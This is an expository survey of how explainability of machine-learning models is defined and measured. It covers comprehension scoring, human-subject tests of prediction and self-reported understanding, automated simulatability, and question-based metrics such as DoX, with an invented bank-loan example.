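# How Much Human Comprehension Makes a Model Explainable: Information Items, Inspectors and Thresholds

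## What it means to call a model explainable

In machine learning, a model is a trained system that maps inputs to outputs. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return a decision to lend or refuse, while a language model takes text and returns a continuation. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so programmers do not write the rules one by one. The people who rely on the model, and often those who built it, may have little idea how it arrives at its results. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make models understandable to people.

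On one natural definition, a model is explainable if suitable people who inspect it comprehend enough of what there is to know about it. This definition leaves open what there is to know, which people are suitable, and how much comprehension is enough. Two people who settle these questions differently can disagree about whether a model is explainable even when they agree on all the facts.

### Why large models are hard to understand

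The most obvious obstacle to understanding a model is its size. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the input, with an output at the end of each path. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, count a shallow tree as explainable to someone who can read such a chart and knows what its questions are about. As the tree grows, many people can no longer understand it from the drawing, even though the drawing still shows every branch. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, make a similar point about regression, a method that multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Researchers often call regression models inherently explainable, but even a trained statistician probably couldn't understand one with 10,000 terms and many complex interactions among them.

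Neural networks are usually even larger. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) described networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Large language models now have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Anyone with the model's file can read the parameters but will learn almost nothing from doing so, because a single number seldom means anything by itself.

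Researchers call a system a black box when an observer cannot see or follow its workings, whether because the system is complex or because its details are secret. A company may understand its own credit model but keep the details from everyone else, so whether a model is a black box depends on the observer. Philosophers similarly call a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements.

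*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance in it, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour exactly. An explanation of a good model in a complex environment therefore has to give up some interpretability or some faithfulness.

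### One decision or the whole model

Many XAI methods explain one decision at a time rather than the whole model. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish local explanations, which cover a single decision or a subset of decisions, from global explanations, which cover the entire model. For example, a refused borrower might learn that the bank would have lent to her if her debts had been $2,000 lower. This is a counterfactual, a local explanation that gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. It may be all she needs, but she still does not know how the model treats other applicants or whether it treats them fairly.

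Merry and colleagues observe that anyone who can explain every prediction of a model can explain a particular one. The converse is false, so a lender who shows that borrowers understand why they were refused has not yet shown that they understand the model.

Some explanations, both local and global, come from a second, simpler model. LIME, a widely used tool, runs the original model on inputs close to the case being explained and fits a simple model to the outputs. A person can understand the simple model completely and still be wrong about the original. Phillips and colleagues therefore have separate principles for whether the audience can understand an explanation and whether the explanation correctly reflects the system.

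### Definitions that name an audience but no amount

Several standard definitions make explainability relative to an audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, produces "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) define explainability in technical specification TS 6254 as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Phillips and colleagues want explanations that are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".

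An example from *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) shows why a definition of explainability has to include the audience. A car's navigation system receives a message about an accident and directs the driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity. An engineer could find the reason in the log of traffic messages. The average driver could not, but a symbol on the map at the place of the accident, which conveys the same relevant fact, might be enough explanation. Bohlender and Köhl conclude that a system is explainable only with respect to some aspect of it and some target group. Merry and colleagues add the purpose of the explanation and the language it uses, including charts and formulae.

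None of these definitions specifies how much a person must understand. "Clear", "comprehend" and "understandable" are all matters of degree, and a reader could take them to mean a rough idea or something near mastery. Bohlender and Köhl leave each field of application to decide what counts as understanding, and they warn that feeling that one has understood is not sufficient. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge objectively whether someone has understood something, and they list general measures of explanation quality as an open challenge.

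Later work has not settled how much understanding an explanation must produce. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of an explanation. Three require an explanation to make its subject understood, understandable or interpretable, while the fourth requires only that it contribute to understanding. The paper adopts the weaker wording, and in a revised version it requires correct information that contributes "measurably". Taken literally, this admits an explanation that teaches a person one small thing, while the stronger wording could exclude every explanation that leaves any question unanswered. Neither can be quite what anyone wants from a test of explainability, and the definitions offer no standard in between.

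*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) comes closer to specifying how much comprehension is required. It proposes asking the audience questions and scoring their answers, but leaves regulators to set a minimum score for each domain.

### Scoring comprehension

The gaps are easier to see in symbols. The scheme below has no canonical author; Bohlender and Köhl's pairing of an aspect with a target group comes close to its first two parts. Call a person who examines the model, and whose comprehension somebody then tests, an inspector. Call each thing about the model that an inspector can comprehend or fail to comprehend an information item, and the fixed list of such items the information space. For inspector s and item i, let

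x(s, i) = 1 if s comprehends i, and x(s, i) = 0 if not.

Each item has a weight w(i), which is zero or more and expresses how much the item matters. The weights sum to 1. With n items, the comprehension score of inspector s is the weighted sum

C(s) = w(1)·x(s, 1) + w(2)·x(s, 2) + … + w(n)·x(s, n).

It runs from 0, for someone who comprehends nothing on the list, to 1, for someone who comprehends all of it. A panel of m inspectors yields m scores, and a verdict needs one number. So choose a summary F, such as the mean or the lowest score, and a threshold T. The model counts as explainable if

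F(C(1), …, C(m)) ≥ T,

and otherwise it does not.

Researchers already score people in a similar way. In the experiment in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), each participant answered eight questions, four about information an explanation gave and four about information it left unspecified, and received a total from 0 to 8. Dividing that total by eight gives a comprehension score with equal weights. Muggleton also used a mean, defining comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people apply what they have studied to new cases. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) restates this definition.

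The scheme reduces understanding to two values of x, whereas Sokol and Flach regard it as a continuous spectrum. Splitting an item into finer ones recovers some of the gradation but makes the list longer. The sum also doesn't measure whether an inspector sees how the items fit together, unless the list includes an item for that. Because x is supposed to record comprehension of the model, an inspector who fully absorbs an unfaithful explanation, and so believes something false about the model, should get a 0.

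People may also have understood less of a model than they could. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) separates explainability from "explainedness", since a model may be explainable before the work of explaining it is finished. A low score after ten minutes with a poor tool is weak evidence that the inspector is unable to understand the model. Bohlender and Köhl likewise allow that a complicated matter may be explainable in one context but not in another where time is short. A description of the inspectors should therefore include how much time and what tools they had.

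### An invented example

Suppose that a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and that five people inspect it, two engineers and three loan officers. The bank, the people and all the numbers are invented. The information space has five items, each with weight 0.2:

1. which inputs the model uses;
2. the direction of their effects, for instance whether more debt lowers the chance of a loan;
3. the model's output for a new case;
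4. what change would reverse a decision;
5. where the model fails.

Items 1, 2 and 5 are global, concerning the model as a whole, while items 3 and 4 are local, concerning particular cases. The list resembles others in the literature. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024), for example, lists questions an explanation may answer, including which patterns a model uses and what would change a prediction.

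| Inspector | 1. Inputs | 2. Direction | 3. New case | 4. Reversal | 5. Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Engineer B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Loan officer A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Loan officer B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loan officer C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Share or mean | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The bottom row shows the share of inspectors who comprehend each item and, at the right, the mean score of 0.6. If the mean is used as the summary, the model just meets a threshold of 0.6 and counts as explainable, but it would not at a threshold of 0.7.

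### Three open choices

The mean score depends first on the choice of items. Suppose the bank drops the item on failures, perhaps because it considers failures a matter for testers, and gives the other four a weight of 0.25 each. The mean rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the model looks more explainable even though the inspectors have learned nothing new. The score also depends on the weights, because it equals the weighted average of the shares in the bottom row. Whoever sets the weights can put the score anywhere between 0.2, with all the weight on where the model fails, and 1, with all the weight on which inputs it uses.

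The score also depends on who inspects the model. The engineers alone average 0.8 and the loan officers alone about 0.47. The engineers' scores matter most if the bank wants to know whether its staff can repair the model. If it wants to know whether a loan officer can tell an applicant what to change, the loan officers' scores matter most, and one of the three loan officers cannot do this. The mean over all five inspectors also does not show that no loan officer can work out the model's output for a new applicant.

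The third choice is the threshold, which includes the choice of summary because a threshold has no meaning until it is clear which score must meet it. Bohlender and Köhl require that an explanation work for any representative member of the target group, which in this scheme amounts to taking the lowest score among representative inspectors. If all five people in the example are representative, the lowest score is 0.4, and a model that passed on the mean at a threshold of 0.6 now fails at the same threshold.

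The same table of results thus supports both "explainable" and "not explainable". Unless the items, the inspectors and the threshold are specified, calling a model explainable expresses little more than approval. If a report instead says "The engineers average 0.8 on these five equally weighted items", another person could check the claim or object that 0.8 is too low.

Published claims often lack this much detail. Of the 105 studies reviewed in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), only 56 defined explainability, even implicitly. Tests on people are much rarer. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 used terms that suggested people were involved in evaluating a technique, and 128 of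 those, 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, and not every paper collected claims that people understand anything. Still, the search would have to have missed a very large number for testing on people to look like normal practice.

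## Testing whether people comprehend a model

A test of comprehension needs a task that people can do if they comprehend the model and probably can't do otherwise. Most researchers who test people ask them to predict the model's output on a new case. The answers are easy to mark, since the right answer is the model's actual output. It is harder to say what a good mark proves, and that depends a good deal on the task.

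### Reading a program and applying it

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues based their test on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. Their participants instead read a logic program, a short list of if-then rules of a kind that a machine can learn from examples. One such program defines a relation that holds between two people if the first is a parent of a parent of the second. A reader who understands the program and knows that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother can tell that the relation holds between John and Harry.

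The comprehensibility of a program P to a population S, written C(S, P), is the average accuracy with which people from S classify new cases after briefly studying P. The cases are drawn at random, and people can no longer see P when they classify them. Inspection time, T(S, P), is the mean time they spend studying P. In the scoring scheme above, each test question would be an information item of equal weight, and the definition of comprehensibility sets no threshold.

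Muggleton and colleagues first tested whether an extra concept makes a program easier to comprehend. A program for "great-grandparent" needs eight rules if it can use only "father" and "mother", but three if it also defines "parent", an extra concept known as an invented predicate. The participants were 87 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the analysis covers 78 of them. Each student answered seven questions about each of four programs, for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, with an uninformative letter in place of the program's name. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw q1 and q2 instead.

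The invented predicate made little difference. Its benefit approached significance only for great-grandparent, and only among students who saw q1 and q2 and answered the questions before naming the relation (p = 0.09). Familiar words in the rules helped, and students who named a relation correctly also answered more questions correctly. A short model can still be hard to understand. The program for ancestor is short but recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. Ancestor was the hardest relation, and only 32 students named it correctly.

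The procedure did not quite follow the definitions. The program appeared again beside the first question, so students did not have to rely on memory, and timing continued until they had answered all seven questions.

For a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a rule of an invented chemistry. Of 43 students, 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got it right. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the comprehension test. The students then saw the rules that Metagol, a system that learns logic programs, had found from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. The other 21 students, who saw Metagol's rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, so most of the first group's gain cannot have come from practice at taking a similar test, though some of it could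 have. The first group could apply a relation that nearly all of them had failed to learn from examples, which met the standard Donald Michie set for machine learning in 1988.

### Explanations that make people worse

The same method can show that an explanation does harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect of what a machine has learned as a difference between two accuracies:

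effect = (accuracy after examples and an explanation) − (accuracy after examples alone).

The explanation is beneficial if the effect is above zero and harmful if it is below.

They tested this on strategies for a game. Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, probably in part because the adults already played well. So they disguised it as the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in another 15. During training everyone saw which move was right, but only one group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. For example, the rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is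 two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.

The main comparison used 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were neither very high nor very low. Explanations helped with positions that a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference in positions that a player could win in one. In positions that took three moves to win, the people who had seen explanations got worse (p = 0.005).

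Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two bounds. The first concerns learning. They picture a learner as searching through all the programs that could be the right one, and they conjecture that an explanation does harm when there are more of these than the group can manage. The limit is

B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n),

where m is the number of templates for rules, p the number of basic concepts, j the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can comprehend. For the Island Game m is 4, and p and j are both 2, so each further rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Judging by participants' written descriptions of their strategies, n was about two for the people recruited online and four for a group of students. That puts the limit at about a thousand programs for the online group and a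 million for the students. The three-move strategy has seven rules, which gives about 34 billion.

Under the second bound, an explanation brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem with the least possible background knowledge. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a computer handles when running the rules. The rule for winning in one move does not reduce the work by this measure, which fits the lack of any effect. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates both bounds and ties the first to the limits of working memory.

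The window fits the results, but it has not been tested rigorously. The value of n came from the same participants whose scores it was meant to explain, and there were only three kinds of position. Only nine students had usable scores, two without explanations and seven with them, and they showed no clear effect. The evidence for harm is therefore one significant result from one sample playing one game. Even so, people who read correct explanations of a winning strategy played worse, so we can't assume that more correct information about a model will raise a comprehension score.

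### Working a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested more familiar kinds of model than logic programs on 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns its total into a yes or no) and a neural network with three units in its middle layer. The tree was presented as a drawing, and the other two as worksheets with blanks for the arithmetic.

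Slack and colleagues first asked participants to run the model on an input and give the correct output, an ability researchers call simulatability. In a "what if" task, they then changed one number in the input and asked for the new output. Participants could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks in which to redo them. The researchers analysed responses from the 930 people who passed an attention check and reported that they had really tried.

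| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These figures look better than they are, because a guess had an even chance of being right. Suppose that a share k of people know the answer and the rest guess, with probability g of guessing correctly. The observed accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, so

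k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

With a guessing rate g of one half, simulation accuracy of 77% on the tree implies that about 54% of people knew the answer, and 60% on the network implies about 20%. On the "what if" task for the network, the results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The correction is rough because people also make arithmetic mistakes, but any comprehension score built from yes-or-no questions needs a similar one.

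To compare different kinds of model, Slack and colleagues counted the operations, such as comparisons and multiplications, that a computer performs when it runs the model on an input. In one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and an answer ten levels down took 32. As the count rose, participants took longer and became less accurate, though the drop in accuracy was clear only for trees. Participants struggled with models that needed more than about 100 operations, but all of those models were neural networks, so the difficulty may have come from the kind of model rather than the count.

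Time is easier to measure than comprehension, and Muggleton and colleagues hoped it could serve as a substitute. In their first experiment, students who took longer did score lower, but the correlation of −0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores, so grading students by time alone would have misjudged many of them. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in all, in which more complex rules slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate. A slow correct answer still shows that the person could work the model out. Time is better treated as something comprehension requires than as a measure of it, and it matters much more to a loan officer with a queue of applicants than to an auditor with a month.

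### Predicting a large language model

A large language model performs billions of operations for every word it produces, so nobody could work through them on a worksheet. In newer tests, people instead predict the model's answer from what they know about the model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, the language model GPT-4's answer, and an altered version of the question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version, first without and then with GPT-4's own explanation of its original answer. This tests counterfactual simulatability by applying the "what if" task to language. With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth consider this a modest improvement in accuracy, but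 a gain of two percentage points among 28 people could easily be chance.

The choice of questions mattered far more. Without explanations, volunteers correctly predicted 82% of the answers when the altered question changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some". They predicted only 36% when the change contradicted an assumption behind the original question, for instance by supposing that France had a president and no king. An examiner could therefore more than double the score by choosing the easier kind of question. Explanations could also mislead. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, thought it showed how GPT-4 would answer about police officers, and predicted the wrong answer.

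Because tests on people are slow and expensive, some researchers have replaced the people with language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the outputs of the first, and scores an explanation by how much it improves the predictions:

Sim = (accuracy with explanations) − (accuracy without explanations).

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as the predictor. Among explanations based on parts of the input, those that pointed to the most influential sentences improved its predictions most. Having a language model rewrite explanations in more fluent prose did not reliably help.

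Such results carry over to people only if people respond to explanations in a similar way, and the evidence for that is weak. Hong and Roth also gave their task to language models, whose predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, when coin flips would have matched about half the time. The language models' accuracy rose by 15 to 30 percentage points on average when they saw explanations, so a researcher who had tested only them would have reported a large benefit. However, these averages cover three explained models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4.

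Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a reason to doubt the substitutes' scores as well. They asked language models to predict how a smaller model would classify texts, such as whether it would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. The smaller model got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the class names. They shared many of the smaller model's mistakes without having seen any explanations or examples of its behaviour. Adding explanations changed little. For the biographies, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which made the smaller model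 less likely to choose that class. Both methods led to the same average score, 71.2%.

Hiding the class names did not solve the problem. Poché and colleagues added a dummy method whose explanations only revealed which hidden class was which, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a dummy in these tests, along with extra cases that the tested model gets wrong. The extra cases are also useful with human inspectors, because a doctor who has never seen a diagnostic model can predict most of its outputs by making the diagnosis herself if the model is usually right.

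Many of these newer tests report how much difference an explanation makes. This is useful for choosing between explanations, but it does not show whether people comprehend the model. A gain of two percentage points could raise accuracy from 50% to 52% or from 95% to 97%, and judging whether the model is explainable requires knowing how accurate people are with the explanation.

### What people say they understand

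Psychologists have good reason to distrust people's own reports of whether they understand a model, though asking for them takes much less effort than testing people. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil discovered what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings went down. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

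Part of the reason may be that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Someone who can operate a device may report understanding it while having no idea what goes on inside.

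Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who inspect a model. They asked 107 online participants to imagine themselves as private lenders and showed them a model that predicted the risk of default from seven facts about a borrower. The explanations gave a number for how far each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. On average, participants rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 before they saw the explanations and 4.75 afterwards. They then answered eight questions about the model's predictions and got an average of 2.66 right, compared with about 1.86 expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, this score suggests they knew roughly 13% of the answers.

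Participants' average rating of their own understanding was still 4.63 after the test, and it fell to 3.64 only when they saw their results. By then 72% of them rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Bad marks would lower almost anyone's opinion of themselves, so the drop alone is weak evidence of an illusion of understanding. The gap between the earlier ratings and the test scores is better evidence, though the two measured somewhat different things. A participant who gave a rating of 4 claimed to understand the relative importance of the inputs, and could be right about that but still unable to say whether the model would put a borrower's risk at 30% or 70%.

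Chromik and colleagues also ran the study with 40 people while a moderator watched. These participants spent more than twice as long on the prediction questions and made slightly smaller errors, presumably because the moderator made them try harder. In Muggleton's experiment, by contrast, longer times went with worse scores.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies how correct explanations are and compares participants' ratings with their ability to predict the model. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. That share fell to 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and to 37% when they were 55% correct. Participants' ability to predict the model fell more steeply. Five ratings, adapted from a standard questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations, correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but at most weakly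 with prediction accuracy (no higher than 0.24). Agreement among its items can therefore make a questionnaire look reliable even when it measures comprehension poorly.

Self-reports can be informative. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants found a picture of the model's decision boundaries easy to understand and a display of its full structure hard, and their test answers showed that they comprehended the content of the picture better. People may judge the difficulty of an explanation fairly well and still misjudge how much it has taught them about the model. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) concludes that researchers should not rely on ratings unless they also have objective measures. Its participants had no expertise in machine learning or the subject matter, and it cites evidence that experts' ratings are more informative.

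### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

Tests of prediction are clearly better than self-reports, but they also measure only part of comprehension. A participant in the study by Slack and colleagues could complete the neural network worksheet by multiplying and adding as instructed, without learning which input mattered most or what the network was for. Someone who knew exactly how the network worked could fail by misplacing a minus sign, or give up because the sums took too long (some took more than half an hour). Slack and colleagues treat their tasks as a minimum, so a model that people cannot simulate does not count as interpretable. That seems too strict when people understand the mechanism but are slow.

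In Ai and colleagues' study, participants often chose the best move in a game without explaining it well. Some had to describe the strategy behind moves they had made earlier. For positions that took three moves to win, nobody wrote a description that met the standard for high quality. Yet the people recruited online had chosen the best move in about half of the three-move positions they described, and the students in about 70%, even though the selection favoured moves they had got wrong or hesitated over. They may have understood part of the strategy, or have had a feel for the game that they could not put into words. Written tests also favour people who write well and are willing to make the effort.

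In the bank example, a prediction test checks whether a loan officer can tell what the model will output for a new case, and a "what if" test comes close to checking whether they know what would reverse a decision. Neither checks whether they know where the model fails. An officer who passes both scores 1 on two of the five items and, on accounts that treat understanding as a set of abilities, has shown only some of those abilities. A test with several types of question covers more of the items, but a single average score could still hide that someone who predicts the outputs well has no idea why they arise.

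## Listing the items of information as questions about the model

Anyone who tests people on a model has to decide what there is to know about it. In 2009, Paul Humphreys, a philosopher writing about computer simulations, defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. If these elements are the information items of the scoring scheme above, and every item has some weight, a model is opaque to any inspector who scores less than the maximum of 1. But Humphreys does not analyse the elements any further, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, so the definition leaves open which items to test.

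### Elements that explain and steps that justify

Zednik specifies the elements by what different people need to explain. An element may be a step in turning an input into an output, or a momentary change in the system's state. It is epistemically relevant to a person if she knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the output. Taken literally, this definition would mean that nobody could be ignorant of a relevant element, so nothing would be opaque. Zednik presumably means elements that a person could cite if she knew them.

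His example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant. A bank teller who enters the data has to know the format for a date of birth. A colleague who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator needs to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. An engineer who wants to remove that association needs to know which internal variables carry it.

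Zednik sorts these needs with questions from the cognitive scientist David Marr. A "what" question concerns which outputs the system gives for which inputs, and a "why" question concerns the regularity in the world that the system tracks. In a probably apocryphal story, a neural network seemed to learn to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. But the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Someone who knew which label it gave every photograph could answer the "what" question and still not know that it was tracking the weather, which is the answer to the "why" question.

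*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) instead takes the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, like the steps of an argument from premises to a conclusion. To know the steps, a person must have access to them and be able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. This may be impossible because the computer discards its intermediate results before anyone can see them, or because it keeps a complete record that is too long to check.

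The number of steps depends on who is counting. Someone who understands a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) can treat its whole operation as one step, while someone who doesn't has to go through its parts.

These two approaches give very different lists for the same model. A list of the steps in a bank model's calculation would not show where the model fails, because the model reaches wrong answers by the same kind of arithmetic as right ones. A list of what a regulator needs would include the failures and leave out nearly all the arithmetic. Durán and Formanek do not expect anyone to master their list. They argue that people can justifiably believe a computer's results without surveying the steps if they have other grounds for thinking the process reliable.

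### Scoring answers to why, how and what for

Other researchers list questions, which an examiner can put to people directly. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, use questions to score texts. They follow the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining is answering questions in order to produce understanding. In their example, "I am good" answers "How are you doing?" but explains nothing, while a reply that also says why the speaker feels good does explain something. They conclude that a text is more explainable when it can answer more basic questions, such as "why", about the things that matter.

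The calculation needs a set A of aspects, which are the things to explain, and a set Q of archetypes, which are general question forms such as "why", "how" and "what for". Combining an archetype q with an aspect a gives a question, such as "What is angina?" A program breaks the text into short clauses called details, finds the details about each aspect and discards near-duplicates. A language model trained to match questions with answers then gives each detail d a pertinence p(d, q, a), which estimates how well d answers the question. The remaining steps apply a small cut-off to the pertinences, then add and average them.

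1. For each question, add up the pertinence of the details about that aspect: P(q, a) = sum of p(d, q, a) over all such details d.
2. For each archetype, take the average over the aspects: R(q) = (sum of P(q, a) over all a in A) / |A|, where |A| is the number of aspects. The list of these averages is the degree of explainability, or DoX.
3. To get a single number, take the average over the archetypes: average DoX = (sum of R(q) over all q in Q) / |Q|.

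Suppose the aspects are heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom. A sentence about a journal accepting an article scores 0 because it covers none of them. The statement that angina happens when part of the heart gets too little oxygen has an average DoX of 0.29. It scores 0.57 for "why" and "how" and 0 for "who" and "when".

Sovrano and Vitali tried the measure on a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor, each with a page that showed the output of an XAI method. Including that output raised the credit page's score from 0.46 to 1.52 and the heart page's from 0.53 to 1.49. With a different language model, the scores were a little over half as high but rose in the same way. The rise was to be expected, since the measure adds up pertinent details and the XAI output added more of them.

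A second test compared the scores with the multiple-choice quiz results of 103 people recruited online for the credit system and 89 university students for the heart disease predictor. Some participants saw only the original page, while others also had explanations drawn from dozens of web pages. The extra material raised the average DoX from 1.19 to 18.75 for credit and from 0.21 to 21.59 for heart disease. People who had it also did better on the quizzes, and the difference was significant for credit (p = 0.007) and for all three ways of presenting the extra material on heart disease (p = 0.0002 to 0.02).

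This support is weaker than it looks. The comparisons covered only the questions whose answers were missing from the original page (five of the seven on credit and 15 of the 18 on heart disease). People who could look up the answers did better than people who could not, which almost any measure that rises with the amount of relevant text would have predicted. Many of the questions also had little to do with the model, such as what LDL is and which type of heart disease is most common in the USA.

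The choice of aspects greatly affected the score. By this measure, the same heart disease page got a fairly good score of 1.49 in the first test and a poor score of 0.21 in the second. In the first test, the aspects were five things about the prediction, such as the patient's risk and the factors contributing to it. In the second, they came from the quiz, which included general medical topics such as cholesterol, chest pain and smoking.

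DoX also has no upper limit, because a longer text can always add more details, and Sovrano and Vitali leave the choice of a threshold to future work. They assume that the text is true, so a false statement about angina could score as well as a true one. The measure involves no inspectors. It estimates whether the text contains the answers to a list of questions. People can learn the answers from the text only if it contains them, but the measure cannot show whether anyone has understood them.

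### A scoresheet without a total

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, also use question types but do not calculate a total. Their scoresheet records which questions a system can answer about its behaviour. Some concern what it did or will do, why, and why not something else. Others are hypothetical and concern what would happen in a different situation, what change would produce a given outcome ("how to be?"), and what changes would leave the outcome as it is ("how to still be?"). Two more boxes cover how the system as a whole works and how well it works. The scoresheet also covers how reliable the explanations are and what the developers have done to make them reliable.

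Assessors use a checklist to decide whether to tick the boxes for the whole system. To tick "how well does it work?", an assessor would normally have to find adequate information on the system's performance, risks and limitations. What counts as adequate depends on the goals of the people concerned. An elderly person with a robot at home needs to know less about how it works than an agency that certifies such robots, so two assessors could correctly fill in the sheet differently for the same robot.

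Winikoff and colleagues filled in the sheet for six systems. ChatGPT, which they asked for travel recommendations, did better than they expected and answered many types of question, but they found no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. The developers of a planning system for a service robot could answer many questions reliably from its log, but they had to construct the answers by hand. A single total score would have let ChatGPT's range of answers make up for their doubtful reliability. The sheet records range and reliability separately, but leaves the reader to decide which system is more explainable. Only its creators had used the sheet when they published it, so nobody yet knew whether other assessors would tick the same boxes.

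### What current methods can answer

A list of reasonable questions may be much longer than the list of questions that XAI methods answer. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, imagine a curious user, Alice, whose spam filter has classified an email as spam. They give her seven questions and eliminate six:

- What distinguishes spam from normal email is a question about the world, while XAI methods explain models.
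- Why the filter classified this email as spam, and how the filter works, are questions about how the filter came to be. A full answer would cover the training data and the procedure that fitted the model to it, which XAI methods generally ignore.
- Whether the filter works like Alice's old one, and why it disagrees with her, have trivial answers for complex models. Two such models hardly ever compute the same function, and nobody expects one to classify emails exactly as Alice does.
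- What distinguishes the emails labelled as spam in the training data from the others is a question that XAI methods address only as a side effect of answering the one that remains.

The remaining question is how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. Renftle and colleagues generalise this question by asking how someone can represent any given model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. Whether an email contains the word "money" is such an attribute. A number that summarises thousands of features of the email may not be interpretable, even if the filter relies on it. For some models, there may be no such function that is also accurate.

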